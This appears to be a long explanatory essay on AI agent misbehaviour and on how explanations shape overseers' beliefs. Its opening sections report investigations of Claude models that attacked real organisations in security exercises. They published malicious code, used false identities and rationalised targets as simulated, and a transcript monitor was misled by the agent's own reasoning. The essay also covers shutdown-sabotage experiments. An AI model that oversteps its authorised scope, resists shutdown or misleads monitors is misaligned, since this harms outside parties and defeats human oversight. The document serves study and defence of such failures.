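On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation.

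If that was the reason, the main remedy was to fix the network. A model that attacks a real company only because it mistakes the company for a fictional one will presumably stop once that mistake is corrected. If it would have attacked anyway, both the network and the model need fixing.

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which it had based on the models' chains of thought, where they regularly called the internet a simulation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had rushed its early analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributed the attacks to the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and to their recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

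Anthropic was most worried about a case involving Claude Mythos 5. Over nearly 1,900 actions, the model published malicious software in a public repository and used information it obtained that way to enter a security company's database. It mostly described its surroundings as simulated.

The investigators first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that its surroundings were real. They showed each result from the transcript to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probably real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated a result as evidence of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

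The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the copies had to answer a question that nobody asked the original. But it shows that the model could read the evidence correctly. Something about the original run's context led it to read the same evidence differently.

Soon after the agent committed itself to publishing the software, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in nearly nine out of ten answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published, it almost never did. The acknowledgements partly returned after a summary replaced the older part of the transcript, which suggests that the accumulated text was affecting its answers.

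The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the investigators described a question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). When it admitted a small chance of real harm and the investigators then asked why it was carrying on, it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it took back the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated.

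### Changing the evidence without changing the behaviour

Resampling is the most direct test of the July explanation. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was simulated, then evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less often. The investigators edited the transcript at two points, one before the model had done anything harmful and one just before it committed to publishing the software. They added technical details that made the systems look more real or more artificial, then let the model continue for five turns.

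At the later point, evidence that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be real, from about 11% of re-runs to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs with or without that evidence. At the earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of re-runs in every condition. In one re-run, the model wrote that the repository looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

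The model's stated belief changed and its behaviour did not, so that belief is a poor explanation of the behaviour. Still, whether the system was real seems to have affected what the model did. When the investigators added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model seems to have stopped when told plainly that a target was real, but not when it had good reason to suspect so. A person who goes ahead in the second situation is risking other people's property, not making an innocent mistake.

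The position of an instruction also mattered. Without a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time. That fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning.

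### Similar attacks with different causes

The July explanation covered three models, but resampling found that different things affected what each one did:

| Model | What it said about the target | What changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs that the target was real had no clear effect. A direct statement that it was real stopped the original attack. |
| An internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | In the original run, it recognised a real company and stopped. It did so in only 5.5% of re-runs, and never when the company's name was fictional. When investigators put a statement that the target was real into its reasoning, it always stopped. |
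| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A record showing that the company had existed for years had no effect. A notice forbidding access cut the share of re-runs in which it touched the target from about 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero. |

An overseer who accepted the July explanation would have tried to convince all three models that their targets were real. This would not have helped with Opus 4.7, which, when asked, already said 89% of the time that its target was real. Its mistake was about permission: it said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to enter the system, but when the investigators asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had. Opus 4.7 therefore needed a clear rule about which systems were off limits.

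### A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. One of its monitors is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the investigators removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

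In the Airbus incidents, the second pilot often shared the first pilot's misunderstanding. Here, the monitor got its false belief from the agent it was supposed to check.

Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not be a general solution. With the internal research model, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning. The monitor did not flag the actions and results alone, perhaps because they did not clearly show that harm had occurred. A monitor might do better to judge the actions first alone and then with the reasoning, and treat a large difference between the two judgments as a warning.

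### What the interpretability tools added

Anthropic used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5's internal state differed from what it wrote. A *natural language autoencoder* turns the network's activity at a given point into a paragraph describing it. The other tool measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that typically comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, the autoencoder description indicated that it was real. The sentences that described the environment as simulated expressed no doubt, but the second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in them, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

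In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which the model called its actions harmless, the autoencoder also consistently described the answer as an attempt to justify continuing. Anthropic points out that "building a justification for continuing" may just be an innocent description of what the model wrote, since it was arguing that its situation was simulated and was going to continue.

These are weak signals, and the company does not treat them as decisive. They matter mainly because they agree with the resampling results, which are a different kind of evidence. If the two had disagreed, it would have been hard to know which to believe.

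Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can make things up and that the second tool gives only scores for single words. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to a finding when both tools give similar results, but still finds those results hard to interpret with confidence.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

A separate incident let another group of investigators test the same model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, ran a security exercise 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and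 used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so an obvious explanation was again that it mistakenly believed they were fictional. AISI's August *Incident Report* was more cautious than Anthropic's July account, and said the institute could not yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

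*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports a replay of the attack. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the earlier part of a transcript with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

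With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every re-run. When the researchers added a section in which they explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 re-runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. They suggest that training may have improved the models' answers to direct questions more than their behavior during long, difficult tasks.

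The AISI replays seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5, since some of the 16 additions were plain statements too. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model saw, whereas AISI's additions were part of a long summary. In Anthropic's experiment with reminders, even a few intervening turns made an instruction much less effective.

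Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's arguments. The software project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model, including less capable ones from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain their use.

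Based on this, the researchers think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion it needed to finish the task influenced how it read the evidence. The one-sidedness is suggestive but not conclusive, because the maintainer was real, and researchers looking for errors may be less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion.

### Do models resist being shut down?

In an earlier dispute, tests supported one explanation and counted against a more alarming one. In July 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, reported that some language models prevented their own shutdown. The models were working through simple maths problems when they received a message that their computer was about to shut down. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs.

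Some models prevented shutdown even after Palisade told them to allow it. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, did so in 47% of tests, even when told to accept shutdown with its task unfinished. When Palisade warned models that they would "never run again", all of them resisted more often. Palisade discussed a survival drive as one possible explanation, but added that the models had probably recognised this scenario as fictional.

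Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were unclear. The models had orders to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. If this conflict was the cause, resistance should disappear once the instructions said which order came first. If the models wanted to survive, a more serious threat should make them resist more. The researchers ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the experiment:

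| What the model faced | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| A shutdown message with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| An earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown took precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, and a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| A shutdown that came only after the task was finished | 100% |

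The figure in the first row is low because DeepMind counted any other action as non-compliance, including looking through the files or trying to submit answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. DeepMind's researchers concluded that the original experiment provided little evidence of a survival drive.

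Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a general wish to survive. It also said that clearer instructions had not eliminated resistance in all the models it tested, even when they put shutdown above every other instruction. DeepMind had found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own in DeepMind's version of the experiment. Palisade used this to illustrate that researchers who search long enough can probably find wording that removes or produces almost any behaviour, but that finding it doesn't explain why the model behaves that way.

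Both groups now accept that the resistance came mostly from the models' tendency to complete their task rather than from a drive to survive. DeepMind's researchers add that the models might still have a mild preference for survival, which this experiment could not measure because small changes in wording had such large effects.

They still differ from some other researchers over how reassuring this is. An agent that resists shutdown to finish its task could do the same on almost any task, so it might be dangerous even if it doesn't value its survival. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the danger is much easier to manage if people can prevent the behaviour by stating their priorities clearly. Either way, overseers learned from the tests that it helps to say explicitly that shutdown comes before the task.

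### Tests that come late and depend on their design

The commander can test a copy of a planning program in minutes, but the investigations of Mythos 5 took weeks and began after the attacks had ended. Anthropic needed 41 days to replace its first explanation with a better one, even though it had the full transcripts and access to the model's internals. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Those tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

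The results also depend on how researchers build the test. Anthropic and AISI each created simulated security exercises in which models might attack outsiders. In Anthropic's exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% (Opus 5) and 33% (Mythos 5.1). In AISI's exercises, by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, but Opus 5 did so in only 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 was much the worst of the three in both sets of exercises, but the newer models look much safer in AISI's than in Anthropic's.

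Some of this difference comes from what the researchers counted. Anthropic's category of severe harm also included creating a false identity and deceiving a person, while AISI counted only the last stage of an attack. In addition, the program that ran Anthropic's exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of AISI's runs. Newer Claude models considered this far more often and attacked less, so AISI cannot tell whether they behave better or are better at noticing tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks may be weak evidence of how it would treat real people.

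### Human motives in the investigators' own accounts

People who test AI models can misread them in the same ways as people who only observe them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI models scheme against their developers with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and interpreted their animals' signs generously. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim, he found that many of Nim's apparent sentences copied signs the teachers had just made.

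Summerfield and colleagues argue that some research on scheming has similar faults. They say it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and attributes human motives to models without establishing them. They recommend that researchers state a clear hypothesis and compare the behaviour with what happens when the supposed motive is absent. DeepMind did this in its shutdown experiment by moving the shutdown to after the task, when the model had no unfinished work to protect.

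The criticism also applies to terms such as "recklessness" and "motivated reasoning". AISI's researchers put "motivations" in quotation marks and say they are difficult to analyse. A plainer explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour is that language models tend to continue the patterns in their transcripts, so a long transcript full of attacks and talk of simulations is likely to produce more of both. The declining effect of reminders fits this explanation well.

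Anthropic's experiments with its internal research model provide partial evidence of something closer to a motive. That model had lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down. In one set of re-runs, new instructions allowed it to end a task that had become impossible, without penalty. When it was given this option on first discovering the loss, it gave up within four turns every time. When it was given the option only after a long debate with itself about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of re-runs. The first result suggests that pressure to finish the task was driving the model's behavior, and the second suggests that its own earlier text had made it harder to stop.

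## Does a correct explanation change what people believe?

The second view depends on correct explanations changing what people believe. Identifying the one fact the commander is missing doesn't help the search robot if the commander hears it and still thinks the robot plans badly. Critics say this often happens. They argue that explanations make people more confident in a machine and more willing to go along with it, but don't correct their false beliefs about it.

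A correct explanation accurately reflects how the agent reached its decision. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that researchers commonly judge explanation methods by a computed estimate of this accuracy. A method could score well even if readers learned nothing from its explanations.

Studies that do involve people measure different things. Suppose the search robot has told the commander about the rubble. A researcher could test prediction by asking the commander which way the robot will go after a crew clears the corridor. To test reliance, the researcher could watch whether the commander takes control when the robot is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. The easiest method is to ask the commander to rate how well they understand the robot, but that measures only how confident they feel. People can rely on an agent appropriately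 while misunderstanding it, so prediction comes closest to showing what they believe, as long as the true and false reasons would lead to different behaviour.

### A helper built to fail

The *StarCraft II* players who called their AI helper "terrible" or "scared" were in the final study of a project funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each player defended a base with two squads of five marines against waves of three enemies. The player could command both squads or hand one to the helper, and scored points for each surviving marine and for the condition of a building.

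Druce and colleagues had deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the waves. Under certain conditions, it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. One rule made it fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. They therefore knew exactly why the helper failed, and could tell whether a player's belief about the cause was true.

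Players received explanations after the game, alongside a replay. A typical explanation was that the helper would have moved somewhere else if there had been more than two enemies in the top half of the map. The researchers produced these explanations using a statistical model of what influenced the helper's choices, which they built from records of several hundred games. According to XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in a collection of explanation software, the model was over 99% accurate on data that had not been used to build it.

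Some players understood the correct explanations but rejected them, saying they "made no sense" because no human would fail in that way. Anyone can recognise fear of big enemies as a motive, but a rule about odd numbers of marines involves no motive.

The researchers found that they had to guide players closely. They introduced each part of the display, led a tutorial, and asked players to read explanations aloud and explain their meaning several times before exploring on their own. They also showed players stark contrasts between good and bad behaviour, with a consistent explanation of the difference.

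After this, players had more accurate mental models, scored higher, and could better tell when the helper would do well or fail. Many also learned to work around its faults, for instance by positioning their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter. This is good evidence that their beliefs had changed, because a player who had only become more cautious would not have known where to lure the enemy.

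The size of the improvement is unclear. The paper charts the results but doesn't say how many people took part, and Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, a summary by the company that led the project, gives no figures either. Players also had more practice by the time they had seen the explanations, although the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. The study did not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the tutorial, the reading aloud and the contrasting cases.

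### Why contrasting cases may work better than a statement

A player might reasonably reject a correct explanation, as a version of the commander's calculation suggests. Suppose a player thinks there is a 1% chance that the helper follows a rule as strange as the one about odd numbers. The player is then told that the helper does follow such a rule, and considers this explanation 18 times as likely if the rule is real as if it is not. The probability of the rule rises only to 15%.

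Suppose the player sees two waves that both have an enemy in the bottom left quarter and differ only in the number of marines. The helper fails with the odd number and succeeds with the even one. This result is certain if the rule is real, but has a chance of ⅓ × ⅔, or about 22%, if the helper fails a third of the time at random. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 4.5. The probability that the rule is real is 79% after two pairs and 94% after three.

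The calculation assumes that nobody picked those waves because they fitted the explanation. A suspicious player might want to choose the waves, which would turn the explanation into a test of the kind the fourth view recommends.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

Anderson and colleagues had less success getting people to predict what an agent would do. Their game-playing program had to attack one of four parts of the map at each decision point. For explanation, some participants saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the features of the game that most affected the program's estimates. Others saw *reward bars*, which show the points of each type predicted for each possible attack. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

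People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions of how the program made decisions than the control group did. People seemed to learn different things from the two kinds. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the program was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it changed its behaviour when it was close to dying, 10 had seen the saliency maps.

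Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, so they could benefit only from earlier explanations. No group became more accurate during the session. When the program did something counterintuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friendly unit, no group did better than guessing.

At three other points, the people given both kinds of explanation made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some people given both tried to account for everything they had seen. That group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Control participants could use simple rules, such as expecting the program to attack the weakest enemy. This rule worked at one of the three points but failed at others, where the program attacked neither the weakest enemy nor the strongest.

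Accurate beliefs about a program may not be enough to predict what it will do. A person can know which factors affect its decisions and still be unable to work out how it will weigh them in a new situation. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) reports a study of 69 people in which explanations redesigned to suit different problem-solving styles significantly improved participants' mental models but, to the researchers' surprise, not their predictions.

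### Explanations that make people agree

Much of the critics' evidence comes from research on AI advice, which usually measures reliance. Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that the AI in these studies would have done even better on its own. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often was therefore likely to raise their scores, whether or not they understood it.

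To avoid this problem, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In studies with 1,626 participants, people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence in that answer. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

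On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with highlighted words as well. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with the logic questions. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes for themselves.

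The researchers also tried presenting the case for a second answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but did not become significantly more accurate overall. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they used the AI, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

These results show that an explanation can make an overseer approve more of an agent's decisions without making the overseer any better at telling which ones are wrong. They do not show that correcting a false belief about the AI would fail, because the participants were trying to classify a review and nobody had set out to correct such a belief.

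### Explanations with nothing in them

In a well-known psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush". But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

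In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations. Another ten got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten got explanations of how the app supposedly calculated calories and nutritional values, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

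| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app produced its results | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The app had no algorithm. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so even the detailed explanations described calculations that never took place. Most people in both explanation groups still felt that they understood them. With only ten people in each group, the exact numbers are unreliable, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence of understanding. Eiband and colleagues recommend that later studies compare real explanations with both empty ones and none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being offered a reason.

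### Newer studies of AI advice

Explanations written by language models seem to have the same weakness as highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that these explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, but that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve.

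People may not need an explanation to be misled in this way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 of them correctly. Seeing the model's answers made people considerably more accurate on those 46 but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the other 76. When people instead worked on smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers, this pattern did not appear, but they did little better than people without help.

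*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This fits the critics' claim that explanations raise confidence, but it does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

People can also rely on AI too little, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this more often than overreliance. The *StarCraft* players who refused to use a helper that worked in two waves out of three made this mistake. According to research reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), explanations that compare one answer with another reduce overreliance but lead people to reject more good advice. The same review reports that overreliance can fall when people have to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Similarly,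 an overseer could write down why they think an agent did something before reading its explanation, which would at least make any disagreement obvious.

### Five weeks with a patrol robot

People spent about 15 minutes on the tasks set by Bansal and colleagues, and at most two hours in the study by Anderson and colleagues. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot for up to five weeks in a rehabilitation unit for elderly patients. The robot patrolled the rooms and sent an alert to the staff's phones if it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

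The researchers repeatedly asked the staff six multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do and how it worked, and how sure they were of each answer. Some questions covered things that a tutorial had explained, and others covered things that the staff had no way to learn from it. For the 19 people who answered both before and after the tutorial, the average results were:

| | Explained in the tutorial | Not explained |
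|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 13% before, 42% after | 24% before, 30% after |
| Felt understanding (0 to 100) | 14 before, 53 after | 16 before, 41 after |

The tutorial improved people's knowledge of what it covered, although they still got more than half of the questions on that material wrong. It also made them feel they understood things it never mentioned, but the small rise in correct answers about those things could easily be due to chance.

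The gap persisted during ordinary use. Staff who spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt they understood it better, but were not significantly more accurate on questions whose answers they could have learned. On the remaining questions, they were less accurate than lighter users. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot works differently from what people intuitively expect, and that nothing in daily use corrected those expectations. For example, the robot classifies a door as closed when it finds no clear path into the room. Someone who assumed it recognised doors by sight would see nothing in its alerts to suggest otherwise.

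The long-term findings are less certain than the tutorial findings. Only about 15 people answered each round of questions, the participants varied from round to round, and the comparison by hours of use included several questionnaires from the same person. People who chose to use the app more may also have already differed from the others.

### Why a false belief can survive

Researchers on automation have only partly explained why false beliefs last. In their review of earlier work, Gebellí and colleagues report that people tend to keep their initial understanding of a system and that explanations do not always change it. But the explanations in those studies may have been too short and basic, and the results differ on whether more information helps. Gebellí and colleagues also cite psychological research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel they understand how something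 works until they have to explain it. This may be why it helped to have the *StarCraft* players say what each explanation meant.

A false belief can also change how people interpret the evidence against it. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), researchers falsely told pairs of participants that an AI was controlling one of the players in a recorded game. Most believed it. When the player behaved like a human, one participant considered whether the AI was "trying to act like a human". The researchers had also said that the AI was unfinished and had flaws, so almost any odd behaviour would have been consistent with an AI player. Nobody corrected the participants while they watched, so the study doesn't show whether their belief would have survived an explanation.

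### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies combined everything needed to answer the question. The 2018 search-and-rescue experiments tested whether explanations helped people judge a plan, but every plan worked. A better experiment would give people a known false belief, explain the truth, and test them on new cases in which the agent is sometimes wrong.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) already used part of the design. Its participants, who were not experts in machine learning, described a normal game-playing agent and a flawed one before and after seeing explanations. They did not know which agent was which and could not change their first answers.

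With the search robot, researchers could first show participants a series of detours in which every corridor with rubble also has a damaged ceiling, and tell them that a safety rule keeps the robot away from such ceilings. In fact, the robot avoids whatever its sensors identify as rubble. One group would then get no explanation, another an empty one ("the robot took this route because its planner selected it"), and another the correct one. A fourth would get the correct explanation along with contrasting cases. All four groups would then face situations like these:

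| New situation | Prediction if the ceiling rule were real | What the robot does | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged ceiling, clear floor | Detour | Uses the corridor | Leave it alone |
| Sound ceiling, rubble on the floor | Uses the corridor | Detour | Leave it alone |
| Sound ceiling, a shadow that the robot mistakes for rubble | Uses the corridor | Detour | Send it down the corridor |

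Participants would predict the robot's route, then see what it did and a camera picture of the corridor, and decide whether to intervene. They would also say why they thought the robot had acted as it did and how sure they were. To distinguish what participants learned from the explanation from what they learned by doing the task, the researchers would withhold feedback until the end. They would repeat the test a few weeks later to see whether the false belief had returned.

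If the correct explanation works, people who receive it should predict the robot's behavior in the first two situations better than people who receive the empty explanation. The situation with the shadow is a harder test, because people who now understand that the robot avoids rubble would also have to notice that there is no rubble.

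## Can an agent tell what its overseer believes?

In the proposed experiment with the search robot, the researchers would know each participant's false belief because they had planted it. A robot in a damaged building has to infer its commander's beliefs, which change whenever another crew calls on the radio. It gets evidence of them only when the commander asks a question, gives an order or takes control.

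The robot could infer the commander's belief from an intervention, because each explanation of the detour called for a different response. A commander who takes manual control probably thinks the robot has planned badly, and one who repeats the order probably thinks it is heading for room B. But by then the commander has already acted on the false belief. Before that, the commander may be silent, which could mean they understood the detour, misunderstood it or stopped watching.

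### One explanation for several possible beliefs

The first work on model reconciliation avoided this problem by assuming the robot knew the person's model. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* still assumes the agent has an approximation of that model. If the approximation is wrong, a short explanation can fail. In the earlier example with three differences, reporting only the rubble was enough until the commander heard that a wall had fallen and so expected the robot to take the shortcut.

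The book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes a *conformant explanation*, a single set of facts that makes the plan the best one in every model the person might have. It also defines an explanation's *robustness* as the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the commander has not heard about the wall:

| What the robot reports | Commander has not heard (0.7) | Commander has heard (0.3) | Robustness |
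|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is blocked | Long route looks best | Shortcut looks best | 0.7 |
| The corridor is blocked, and the shortcut's floor is impassable | Long route looks best | Long route looks best | 1 |

The robot can cover both possibilities by reporting one extra fact. It could instead ask whether the commander has heard about the wall, then report one or two facts as needed, which would average 1.3 facts plus a question and an answer. The amount of communication grows quickly, since each additional fact the commander may or may not know doubles the number of possible models. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent working with a set of possible models may have to ask many questions or give a lot of information.

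### Predicting what will puzzle people

Their alternative is to train a program to predict which of the robot's moves will puzzle people, without reconstructing what those people believe. They recruited 45 people online to watch a simulated warehouse robot carry a fragile box and detour to an inspection station. Each person watched eight runs and marked the moves that made no sense to them. After the first run, they began receiving short messages, in random order, about how the robot worked.

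The researchers trained a simple program on the answers of 38 participants. It scored 0.935 on answers left out of its training, though that score is hard to judge without knowing how many moves were puzzling. The program also predicted that people would accept the detour once they knew that fragile boxes needed inspection, because they could work out for themselves that this box was fragile. That explanation is shorter than the one the formal method would have given.

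This approach moves the work to an earlier stage, when designers have to collect answers from people who know about as much as the eventual user. It also detects puzzlement, not false beliefs. A commander who wrongly thinks a rule about damaged ceilings caused the detour would not be puzzled by it. The researchers excluded seven participants who found nothing odd in the first run. Some may have paid little attention, but anyone who had invented a false reason for the detour would have given the same answers.

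Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that their method would work just as well with false messages, as long as those messages stopped people from being puzzled.

### Working out the mismatch from a question

Dialogue requires the least advance knowledge of the person. With the wheelchair robot built by Besch and colleagues, the kind of question the user asks points to a particular false belief about the robot:

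| The user asks why the robot can't ... | What the user wrongly believes |
|---|---|
| grasp the pineapple | The robot knows what a pineapple is |
| pick up the purple mug | The robot has detected a purple mug in the room |
| cut the apple | The robot has learned to cut |
| pour into the green mug | The robot is ready to pour, when by its own records it is not yet holding a bottle |

There is also a fifth case, in which the robot can do what the user asks and the user is wrong to think otherwise.

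The accuracy tests described earlier covered only explanations for undetected objects and unmet conditions. The researchers demonstrated the other cases in a short trial on the real robot. The language model that interprets the questions can still misread loose wording. In one early example, it treated a "greenish mug" as detected because there was a green apple in the room.

The method also depends on the user asking. The wheelchair user will probably ask, because the robot has failed to do something they want. A commander who is sure that the robot plans badly sees no reason to ask and may take the controls instead.

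### Keeping a record of what a partner has seen

A robot can sometimes infer that a person has a false belief before the person says or does anything. Psychologists test young children for this ability with a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves, and somebody else moves it. To pass, the child has to say that the first person will look in the old place.

A robot can pass a similar test by keeping two records, one of where things are and one of where each person last saw them. When an object moves, the robot updates a person's record only if that person could have seen the move. The robotics group led by Rachid Alami in France has developed such systems since at least 2012. *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) deals with a harder case, in which the person can see into a box and the robot cannot. Its simulated person updates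 their beliefs perfectly rationally, but real people may not.

The equivalent record for a commander at a screen would list what the robot has sent and what the screen has displayed. But people don't notice everything in front of them. A system that assumed the officers of the *Royal Majesty* knew whatever was displayed would have wrongly recorded that they knew about the switch to dead reckoning, because the letters "DR" were on the display.

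### When to speak

A robot that detects a false belief still has to decide whether to mention it. In *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016), Alami's group has the robot speak when the belief could disrupt the shared plan, for instance when the person doesn't know that the next step is theirs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MindHelper*, use a stricter rule under which the robot stays silent until the false belief blocks what the person is doing. In their example, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot does nothing until he fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator.

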